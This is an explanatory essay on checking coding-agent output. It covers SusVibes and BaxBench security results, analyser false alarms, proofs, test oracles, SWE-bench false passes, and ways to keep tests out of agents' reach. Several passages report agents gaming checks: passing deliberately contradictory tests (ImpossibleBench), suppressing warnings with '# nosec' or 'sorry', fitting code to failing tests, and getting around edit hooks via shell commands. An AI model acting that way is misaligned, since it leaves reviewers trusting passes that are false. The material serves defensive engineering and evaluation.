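Agents are much better at writing code that works than code that is secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features in real Python projects. Human developers had first written each feature with a security flaw and later fixed it. The agent receives a description of the feature that does not mention the flaw. The project's functional tests check whether the agent's code works, and further tests, mostly from the security fix, check whether it has the same flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent harness, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

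Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has since run newer models on an extended version of the benchmark. The scores below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Agent and model (2026) | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
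|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (February) | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The secure share tripled in seven months, but more than half of the working patches in September still had the flaw. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, gives 36.9% for Fable 5.1 instead of 37.4%, a difference of one task. Compagna also notes that the scores exclude runs in which the agent recovered the known fix, for instance from the project's history (17 runs for Fable 5.1 and none for Astra). Human developers had made a security mistake in every task, so agents presumably do better on ordinary code.

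Many of these flaws give a static analyser very little to match. One SusVibes task asks for a Django function that checks a password. The secure version runs a dummy check even when an account has no usable password, so that the response always takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately in that case, and an attacker could use the timing difference to find out which usernames exist. Haynes describes another task, from the compiler for the Vyper language, in which the code must copy an array's data before it stores the array's length. If the order is reversed, a bounds check can pass when it should fail. Either order compiles and passes every functional test. A general-purpose rule is unlikely to catch either mistake.

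Attacking the program can reveal flaws like these. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system that attacks the changed code before accepting a patch and returns any successful attack to the agent as an example to repair. This raised the security score on SusVibes for every configuration reported. The problem also occurs outside Python. On *SecureVibeBench* (2026), which has 105 tasks in C and C++, the best agent tested produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of tasks.

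BaxBench tests whether models can write complete web back ends, in 28 scenarios and 14 programming frameworks, that work and withstand real attacks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports the leaderboard scores for Claude Opus 4.5 as of October 2026. The model's code was correct and secure in 56.1% of tasks. When the prompt listed the weaknesses that the attacks would exploit, this rose to 68.6%, although the share of correct programs fell from 86.2% to 80.9%. So the model could avoid some flaws that it introduced when it wasn't warned about them. Nobody can write such a prompt for ordinary work, because it requires knowing the flaws in advance.

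Farinha tried a more realistic version, giving the model security requirements from a general manual, chosen without looking at the tests. Over 28 tasks, the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, while the number that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18. The secure share of working programs therefore rose from 65% to 86%. Some programs failed because they were too strict. One would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied, and another required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used a shorter one. Farinha wrote the manual and ran each task only once per prompt, so these results are only suggestive.

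### Needless edits and silenced warnings

When human developers get too many false alarms, they start ignoring the tool, which leaves the code unchanged, but models tend to act on the alarms. The BaxBench specification requires the server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which means all network connections, because the tests reach it from outside its container. A Semgrep rule flags that setting as dangerous. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. A server changed in this way may run on the developer's machine but be unreachable once deployed.

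An edit can also remove a warning without fixing the fault. On RiskyPy, between 8.6% and 12.1% of the alerts that interrupted models ended with the alert gone and the program working but still insecure. Some of those programs may have been insecure because of a separate flaw that the analyser never reported, so the true rate of warnings removed without a fix is probably lower.

Blyth and colleagues include an edit that removed an injection risk but broke the code. The program counted the rows in a database table by inserting the table's name into the query text, and Bandit warned of possible injection. GPT-4o changed the query to `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?` and passed the table name as a parameter. The researchers count the warning as resolved, but the program's database, SQLite, accepts parameters only for values and not for table names, so the new query fails every time. The function catches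 the error, prints a message and returns nothing.

Old warnings cause a different problem. The first scan of a large code base can produce hundreds of them. If an agent has to clear them all before its change is merged, it will edit files unrelated to its task, and somebody must check those edits. If the agent is allowed to ignore them, a new warning is easy to miss among the old ones.

### Making analyser reports useful

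CI can remove most of the clutter by scanning the code before and after a change and reporting only the new findings. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, used this approach to find the weaknesses introduced by each commit (a saved set of changes). It ran Semgrep before and after each commit and kept findings only in files that the commit had modified. The comparison should match findings by rule and flagged code, not by line number, because adding one line at the top of a file moves everything below it.

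Restricting the report to changed files can hide a fault that the change introduced. Suppose an old function builds a database query from its argument, and its callers have passed it only fixed text. An agent now adds a page that passes it user input. This creates a vulnerability, but the dangerous line is in a file that the agent did not change. Comparing full scans from before and after the change would reveal it, if the tool follows data across files. The old findings still need attention, but as a separate task, not as a condition for accepting unrelated changes.

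New suppressions should count as findings too. Most tools let a programmer turn off a warning with a comment, such as `# nosec` for Bandit or `# type: ignore` for mypy, and an agent told to produce a clean report can easily add one. Some suppressions are legitimate. Real Python mentions a hardcoded secret that is a deliberate test key. CI can list each new suppression in the diff so that someone other than the agent can decide whether the reason given is good enough. New `unsafe` blocks in Rust and new uses of `any` in TypeScript should be reviewed the same way. The agent should not be able to edit the analyser's settings.

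Project-specific rules can prevent many of the false alarms. A team whose servers run in containers can switch off the 0.0.0.0 rule for the file that starts the server. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing such alerts before they reach the model, because telling the model to ignore them achieved little. They also suggest, but did not test, making the model either fix each finding or justify the flagged code against the specification. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) takes a more systematic approach. It traces the causes of CodeQL's false alarms on Java projects with 167 known vulnerabilities, revises the queries to account for them, and studies whether agents can adapt the queries to a particular project.

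A team can also write rules for its own conventions, with messages that explain the fix. In the table-name case, Bandit's message was "Possible SQL injection vector through string-based query construction", which is accurate but doesn't mention that the usual fix will fail. A project's own rule could add: "A table name cannot be a parameter. Check it against `ALLOWED_TABLES` before building the query."

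The evidence that such advice helps is weak. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Steering, which included a recommended fix for each rule, scored 64.4%, against 45.7% for a method that passed on only the analyser's message. But with the larger Qwen model, Steering scored lower, at 30.6% against 35.2%. The two methods also differed in other ways.

### Machine-checked proof

Types place fairly weak constraints on what a function does, and some tools let programmers specify much stronger ones. In Dafny, a language built for this purpose, the programmer gives a function a precondition, which must hold when it starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. A verifier then tries to prove that every run meeting the precondition also meets the postcondition. In proof assistants such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Both kinds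 of proof cover every input that meets the precondition, rather than only the inputs somebody chose to test.

For `moving_averages`, the precondition could be that the window *w* is at least 1 and no longer than the list. The postcondition could be that the result has exactly *n* − *w* + 1 entries and that entry *i* is the average of the *w* numbers starting at position *i*. The faulty loop would fail verification because its result is one entry short. But if the postcondition required only that every entry be the average of some window, the faulty function would pass with a valid proof, because 1.5 and 2.5 are both averages of windows.

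The risk is now in the specification. If the agent writes the specification too, its misreading of the task can end up in it, much as errors entered the checking programs in *SpecGuardBench*. A specification can also leave out something that matters. The flaw in Django's password function was how long it took to run, which a proof that it returns the right answer for every input would not cover.

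Proof checks can also be suppressed, because Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof and issues only a warning. CI should therefore reject any proof that depends on `sorry`. Reviewers can then rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof and spend their time on whether the specification describes what the user needs.

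## What does a passing test suite show, and who should write the tests?

Tests are far easier to write than proofs, and most projects already have some. Each test runs the code and compares the outcome with an oracle, so how much a pass shows depends on where the oracle came from and how much of the required behaviour it covers.

### Four kinds of test

A unit test calls one function and compares the result with an expected value that somebody wrote down. For `moving_averages`, the function in the previous section, it could be:

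```rust
assert_eq!(moving_averages(&[1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0], 2),
           vec![1.5, 2.5, 3.5]);
```

The faulty version returns only 1.5 and 2.5, so it fails the test. The oracle is the list on the second line, which anyone can work out by hand. If an agent had instead run the faulty function and copied its output into the test, the test would have passed.

An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. Suppose `moving_averages` supplies a chart on a web page. The test uploads a file of four daily temperatures, chooses a two-day window and checks that the chart shows three points. The oracle is someone's description of what the user should see. This kind of test can find faults between the parts, such as a page that sends the window size in the wrong format, but it runs slowly and often breaks when the page layout changes.

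A property test generates many inputs and checks a rule that must hold for all of them. For a list of *n* numbers and a window *w* between 1 and *n*, the result must have *n* − *w* + 1 entries. The faulty function breaks this rule on every input, but it always satisfies another correct rule, that each average lies between the smallest and largest numbers in the list. Nobody has to work out expected values for a property test, but a correct rule can still be too weak to catch a fault.

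A differential test runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their results. If an agent rewrites `moving_averages` to make it faster, the old version can be the oracle. This suits any change that should preserve behaviour, including the translations from C to Rust described earlier, but it suits a bug fix less well because the old version contains the bug. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that copying expected values from a buggy program can make the tests require the behaviour that needs to change.

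### The two-part test of a bug fix

A bug fix has to repair the fault without breaking anything else, and each requirement needs its own tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, has both sets for every task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the fail-to-pass tests must fail before the fix and pass after it, and the regression tests must pass both before and after. The agent sees neither set. Most of the evidence below comes from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened in 2024.

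Running a new test on the old code takes little effort but is easy to forget. If the test already passes there, a pass after the fix gives no evidence that the fix worked. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a model-written test that checked only comparisons with null, which the buggy program already handled correctly.

The regression tests matter even when the fail-to-pass tests are good. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, gave two models the real fail-to-pass tests and let them revise their code until it passed. Of the patches that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed regression tests.

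Old tests must keep passing, with one exception. If an old test expects the behaviour that the user reported as a bug, the test has to change along with the code. Someone other than the agent should confirm that the old test was wrong, because an agent that has broken a working feature could give the same explanation for a failing test.

A new test can also satisfy the two-part rule and still be wrong. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* includes tests that fail on the buggy program and pass on the model's patch, but fail on the developers' fix. In these cases, the test and the patch were based on the same misreading of the issue.

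### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's attempts is right, that right attempts always pass the tests, and that wrong ones pass with probability *f*. The tests then accept a share *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all attempts, of which (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong. The wrong share of the accepted changes is therefore

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *f* = 0.2, the tests catch four in five wrong attempts. When the agent is right 70% of the time, 100 attempts produce 70 correct passes and 6 false ones, so about 8% of the accepted changes are wrong. When it is right only 40% of the time, they produce 40 correct passes and 12 false ones, so about 23% of the accepted changes are wrong. A pass from the same test suite is therefore weaker evidence that a change is correct when the task is harder for the agent.

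Suppose the agent makes another independent attempt whenever the tests fail, and stops at the first pass. A passing attempt is just as likely to be wrong whether it is the first or the fifth, so 23% of passing changes are still wrong. But more changes pass, so the number of wrong ones rises. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, 52 changes pass, and 12 of them are wrong. If the agent retries until every task has a passing change, 100 pass, and about 23 of them are wrong.

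Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes retrying worse than this. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on half of 100 tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. After one attempt at each task, the tests have accepted 60 changes, 10 of them wrong. Most of the remaining tasks are hard ones, where a change that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If the agent retries until everything passes, about 33 of the 100 accepted changes are wrong, double the 17% share after one attempt.

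Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect using HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They accepted programs that passed the original unit tests, then checked them with a much larger set. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests. When they subtracted a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing. It was sometimes zero for weak models and high penalties. The models are old, but the same calculation applies to any agent whose tests let some wrong changes through.

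### Fitting the code to the test

When an agent reads the failure message and edits its code to pass the test, its attempts are not independent. This can raise *f*, because an edit may pass the test without meeting the requirement.

Ahmed and colleagues describe one case in which Django's administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. A model-written test checked one example, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The first patch failed it, so the model revised the code to convert the value to JSON and to show the "empty" placeholder if conversion failed. The revised patch passed. But the developers' test also includes a value that can't be converted and requires the page to show it in its original form, whereas the patch would have shown the placeholder instead of the user's data.

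The researchers measured how often this happens on 449 tasks, using tests that a model had generated from the issue descriptions. Before any revision, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the generated tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's tests. The model then had up to 15 rounds to revise each of the other 220 patches or its test. After that, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's. This raised the overall share of passing patches that failed the benchmark's tests to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

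The revision loop was not the only cause of these false passes. The 220 tasks were those on which the first patch had failed, so they were probably harder than average, and even independent retries would have given more false passes on them than on typical tasks. Thirteen of Claude's 18 new passes were still wrong when the test was hidden and the model was told only whether it had passed.

### How many wrong patches pass good projects' tests?

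The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the projects' own developers, so they resemble those a well-run team has. Several groups have looked for wrong patches that pass these tests.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents as of December 2025 and wrote stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%). The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

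In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. A password made up only of digits may be stored as a number, which must then be converted to text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 patches that failed to do this conversion still passed. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

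*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, a language model then tried to write a test that the patch would fail but the developers' fix would pass. This audit rejected nearly a third of the passing patches, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2%.

These figures imply a much higher *f* than the 0.2 used above. If every rejection was justified, the tests had accepted 44% of the wrong patches by the leading agent in *SWE-ABS* and 64% of those by Claude Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that agents run tests before they submit, so many of the remaining mistakes are ones that tests tend to miss.

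But a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix can still be correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used differential tests to compare 877 passing patches with the developers' fixes. Wu and colleagues reported that 260 behaved differently on at least one input. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often a sign that the issue had not specified what should happen. The audit of Claude Opus 4.8 used the same kind of comparison, so its estimate of wrong patches may be too high.

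SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. Simply running all of the developers' tests also showed that 68 of the 877 patches, or 7.8%, were wrong. A team that saves time by running only the tests nearest to a change probably misses some faults of this kind.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those tasks. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another task's description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests check the fixes for three bugs.

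The figure does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI selected tasks that a model had trouble with. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated the share at 5% to 10%. OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

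Most of these tests were reasonable originally, because the developer who wrote the test had also chosen the function's name. They become unfair when someone else has to pass them without knowing that name. A team can create the same problem by giving an agent a one-line request and judging the result with tests written for a particular design.

False alarms also make a pass less informative. If the tests reject a share *e* of the right attempts, the formula's term for right attempts that pass falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *e*). With *p* = 0.7, *f* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.2, the wrong share of accepted changes rises from 8% to 10%. Strengthening a test suite can therefore backfire if the new tests are too strict. Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required details of the developers' fix.

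Flaky tests cause intermittent false alarms. They pass on some runs and fail on others although the code is the same, usually because they depend on timing, network access or the order in which tests run. Even if each test fails at random only once in 10,000 runs, a suite of 1,000 such tests will report a failure for nearly one correct change in ten.

Many teams rerun failed tests and accept any pass, which hides intermittent faults in the code. If a change introduces a timing error that makes a test fail half the time, the test has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three runs. It is safer to run the failing test many times on both the old and the new code. If it fails about equally often on both, the change is probably not to blame, and someone can repair the test separately.

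The program that reads the test logs can also contain errors. Wu and colleagues describe an audit in which correcting this program changed the verdicts on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches, even though the tests had not changed.

### What maintainers think of passing patches

A patch can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with code review.

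In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none of the 15 ready to merge. All four passing patches included too few tests, three had poor documentation, and one lacked part of the core functionality. The researchers estimated that a passing patch would take a person 26 minutes to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do the whole task.

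Four patches are very few, and the reviewers did not work on the projects. A larger study by METR (2026) avoided both problems. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, without being told which had come from an AI. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently often disagree with one another or with earlier decisions. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

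After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. They rejected some for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to resolve the issue, and only these are false passes in the sense used here.

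The maintainers had no CI results, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. Many of the complaints were about conventions, so METR thinks better instructions could resolve a good part of them.

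### Coverage and mutation testing

Teams need some way to tell how good their tests are before a wrong change gets through. The usual measure is coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. A function that sets a shop's delivery charge shows what it leaves out:

```rust
fn delivery(total: u32) -> u32 {
    if total >= 50 { 0 } else { 5 }
}
```

One test checks that delivery is free for an order of 80, and another checks that it costs 5 for an order of 20. Together they run both branches, so coverage is 100%. Coverage would still be 100% if the tests called the function without checking the results.

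Mutation testing measures whether tests notice faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each (the copy is then a mutant), and runs the tests on every copy. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the fraction of mutants that make a test fail. Consider four mutants of the delivery function:

| Planted fault | Order of 80, expects 0 | Order of 20, expects 5 | Caught? |
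|---|---|---|---|
| Free delivery replaced by a charge of 1 | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Charge of 5 replaced by 6 | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| `>= 50` replaced by `> 50` | Passes | Passes | No |
| `>= 50` replaced by `>= 60` | Passes | Passes | No |

The score is 50%, and the two surviving mutants show that no test checks what happens near the limit. A test that expects free delivery for an order of exactly 50 catches both. No test can catch a mutant that behaves the same as the original code, such as one that replaces `>= 50` with `> 49` when totals are whole numbers. Somebody has to recognise such mutants and leave them out of the score.

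Yu and colleagues compared how well the two measures guide a model in improving its tests. Without further guidance, the model's tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. That number rose only to 198 when the model also received a list of lines its tests had not run, but to 251 when it also had to catch plausible wrong versions of the developers' fix. Low coverage is still a useful warning. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, the generated tests ran a median of 100% of the changed lines in correct patches, but less than 80% in wrong patches that passed the tests.

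For decades mutation testing was more popular with researchers than with companies. One reason is computing time. Running a five-minute test suite on each of 200 mutants takes nearly 17 hours. Planting faults only in the lines that a change touches, and running only the tests that reach them, greatly reduces this time. Another reason is that simple rules produce many mutants that nobody cares about. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes ACH, a system that Meta has deployed on large industrial code bases. Engineers describe a concern in ordinary language, a language model plants faults relevant to it, and the system generates tests that catch them. According to the paper, language models have helped remove some of the obstacles to industrial use. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) explores a further step, having the model take the existing tests into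 account when it chooses which faults to plant.

A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's present behaviour, so a high score does not show that the code is right. If an agent writes the faulty `moving_averages` and a test that expects 1.5 and 2.5, that test will catch most faults planted in the function. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a fix that the developers had already accepted, but a team checking a new change has no such fix.

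### Do agents benefit from writing tests?

Many teams tell their agents to write tests for every change. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to see how writing tests relates to success. All the agents used the same simple harness, which let them run shell commands and left most decisions about testing to the model.

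In 3,000 of the runs, six models used the harness's standard prompt, which briefly recommends testing edge cases. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files in only 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% and wrote new test files in 83.6%. MiniMax M2 wrote them most often, in 98.6% of tasks, and solved 61.0%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the tests contributed.

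The other 2,000 runs are more informative. The researchers gave four models a changed prompt and compared each with its own earlier runs on the same 500 tasks.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked | Tasks solved, before and after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 93.2% | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
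| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant, but the tests may still have mattered. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the data are compatible with a loss of 32 tasks. Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but with the new prompt it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

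Much of the agents' test code printed values without checking them. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and 5 that compared one with an expected result. Printing may help the agent understand the program, but only the agent reading the output can judge whether it is correct, so CI has no check to run later.

The study's results don't count against existing, human-written tests. Agents could run the projects' own tests under every prompt, and could try out code with short commands that created no test file. The study compared adding new test files with relying on these other checks, in projects that already had good test suites. An agent working in a project with no tests might lose much more by not writing them. The researchers also didn't measure how much new tests help with later changes, which is the main reason developers keep tests.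 A task counted as solved if the patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests, so a wrong patch could still have counted as a success even if the agent's own test would have exposed it.

### Who should write the tests?

Agents are much better at writing a test that detects a known fault than one that reliably separates correct fixes from wrong ones. Wu and colleagues cite SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests on large collections of right and wrong patches for 619 tasks. In the best configuration, the generated tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix in 59.3% of tasks, but they also classified every other patch correctly in only 9.2% of tasks. That standard is harsh, since one error in a large collection counts as failure. But generated tests also filtered patches poorly in SWT-Bench, another benchmark, where 47.8% of the patches they accepted were correct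 and they rejected four-fifths of the correct ones.

Experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent's main difficulty is working out what the code should do. They used formal specifications instead of tests, but code can be checked against either. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of tasks without a specification, and between 83.8% and 85.6% when it wrote its own and checked its code against it. When it received a correct specification, it solved 95.1% on average. Only part of this gain came from learning which functions to change. The most common flaw in the agent's own specifications was that they covered too little of the required behaviour.

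A specification in structured English also raised the share of tasks on which the patch passed both the hidden tests and the audit, from 58.2% to 80.0%. These results are a best case, because the pipeline that generated the specifications had access to the developers' fix and the hidden tests. A person describing a feature that does not exist yet will leave things out.

Still, it seems clear enough that the expected results should come from a person, or from a document that the agent did not write, and that the agent can write the code that checks them. For the delivery charge, a product manager need only write that an order of 50 is free and an order of 49 costs 5. The agent can turn this into tests, add the set-up code and suggest further cases, such as an order of zero. Someone then has to read the new expected values, which usually takes much less time than reading the change.

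When a change should preserve the program's behaviour, the existing tests and the old version already provide the expected results. The agent can then write any number of tests comparing the old and new versions, and a person has to check only the cases where they differ.

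## How are the checks kept out of the agent's reach?

Once a person has approved the expected results, the team must make sure the agent can't change or bypass them. Models under pressure to pass tests sometimes do so without completing the task as specified. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that GPT-5 passed 76% of a set of software tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the specification.

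An instruction is the easiest safeguard to add, but also the weakest. Zhong and colleagues had already told the models to leave the tests alone and to stop if a test was wrong. Strict wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks from large projects.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare a written rule with an enforced one. Three coding agents worked on small projects connected to a mock web service, with certain requests forbidden. They worked with or without a 278-word rules file, and in both cases a filter stood between the agent and the service. Agents tried to send forbidden requests in five of 90 steps, two with the rules file and three without it, and the filter blocked them all. In 45 runs with no filter and an unrelated text in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.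 Because of a scripting error, the rules file was never tested without the filter, so the study doesn't show how much the file would prevent on its own.

### A failing test committed before the fix

For bug fixes, Anthropic recommends asking the agent to reproduce the bug as a test, running it, and confirming that it fails for the expected reason. The engineer commits the test before asking for a fix. During the fix, a hook (a script that the harness runs before an action and that can block it) prevents edits to test files. Alternatively, the reviewer can reject any change that modifies a test.

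The reason for the failure matters because a test can fail on a misspelled file name, and correcting the name would then look like a fix. Committing the test preserves it as it stood before the agent had written any code that needed to pass it. Anyone can later compare that version with the current one, provided the agent can't rewrite the branch's history.

A faulty patch can pass such a test, so Anthropic's phrase "proof the bug is gone" is too strong. The Django `flush` test was older than the faulty patch that passed it, and nobody had edited the test. If the agent wrote the test, a person also has to read the expected result before the commit.

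### Denying write access

A hook protects the tests only from the actions it inspects. If it inspects only the editing tool, the agent can still change the tests through shell commands or the programs those commands start. Operating-system permissions are stronger. If the agent runs under a user account that can read the tests but not write to them, the restriction applies to every program the agent starts.

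Protection should cover everything that can change a check's result: sample data and helper files that the tests load, analyser settings, build files, CI definitions and the hook's own settings. Rust programmers often put unit tests in the same file as the code, so file permissions can't lock the tests without also locking the code. Tests that need protection should go in a separate directory.

The code host can add a second barrier. On GitHub, administrators of private repositories can reject any push that changes files at listed paths, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. This works even if the agent's machine is misconfigured.

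In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, making tests read-only stopped models from editing them without lowering their performance on ordinary tasks. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, and less with models that relied on other ways of passing. Code can still pass read-only tests without meeting the requirement.

### Rerunning everything in CI

Even a protected test can give a misleading pass in the agent's workspace, so CI should run every check again on a fresh machine. It should take the tests, build files, analyser settings and its own instructions from the protected branch, the shared version of the code that nobody can change without meeting the merge rules. It should take only the source changes from the agent's branch.

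CI's own instructions are the easiest of these to get wrong. They are usually in a workflow file in the same repository as the code. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that an ordinary pull request runs its own version of the workflow file. A change that edits the file therefore also changes the checks run on it.

The `pull_request_target` trigger takes the workflow from the default branch instead, but it also gives the job access to the project's secrets and, by default, a token that can write to the repository. If the job then runs code from the pull request, that code can use both. GitHub set 2 December 2026 as the date for blocking this trigger by default in public repositories. Until December 2025, the trigger could also run an outdated workflow from another branch, even if the team had already fixed a flaw in that workflow on the default branch, according to GitHub's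 *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

Organisations on GitHub's enterprise plan can do better by keeping the workflow in a separate repository and requiring it to pass before any merge. GitHub ignores filters in such a workflow, for example one that would skip changes to certain paths, so the workflow always runs.

A trusted workflow can still call untrusted files. If it runs `make test`, the command follows the Makefile in the agent's change. The workflow therefore has to restore the protected copies of the build and test files before it runs the command. It can run the agent's new tests in a separate step, as extra evidence.

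By default, CI does not run on pull requests from Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, until a person has looked at the change and approved the run. GitHub advises that person to check especially for edits to workflow files. Waiting for approval slows work, and teams can turn the rule off, but they should do so only if the agent's code can't reach any secrets in CI.

### Tests the agent never sees

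An agent can't fit its code to a test it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, models' pass rate on the contradictory ones fell almost to zero. Hidden tests also catch honest mistakes. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed the hidden ones, depending on the method. In one configuration, all 55 programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, but five failed the hidden tests. More rounds of revision could not have helped, because the model had no visible test failures to fix.

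*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that builds agents from written specifications and keeps 30% to 60% of the tests hidden. The agent sees the main example of each rule, and the hidden tests include limits and reworded versions of the same case. For the delivery charge in the previous section, the agent might see the tests for orders of 80 and 20 but not those for 50 and 49. For the hidden tests to be fair, the written rule must still state the limit.

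Hidden tests can also leak to the agent by accident. In a first run of BOBA, Cuadron and Gupta applied each request's hidden tests inside the agent's workspace and saved the result, so the agent could read those tests while working on the next request. For the main run, they graded a throwaway copy of the agent's work instead. CI logs can leak tests too if the agent can read them.

Dhuri stored the hidden tests where the agents' user account could not read them, then searched 807 step records for signs that an agent had read them anyway and found none. But the same set-up left four companies' access keys in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all four while listing its settings. A team that relies on isolation should check the logs for such failures.

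Hiding tests has drawbacks even when it works. In *ImpossibleBench*, it lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks. In BOBA, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 passed 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they could see the tests from earlier requests. They could use those tests to spot regressions and learn names and conventions that later requests assumed. *Building to the Test* (2026) found that agents without the tests built too little of the requested library, while agents with the tests passed them but left the library unused or missing. A sensible compromise is to show the agent the existing regression tests and every name it must use, and to hide only some of the tests for new behaviour.

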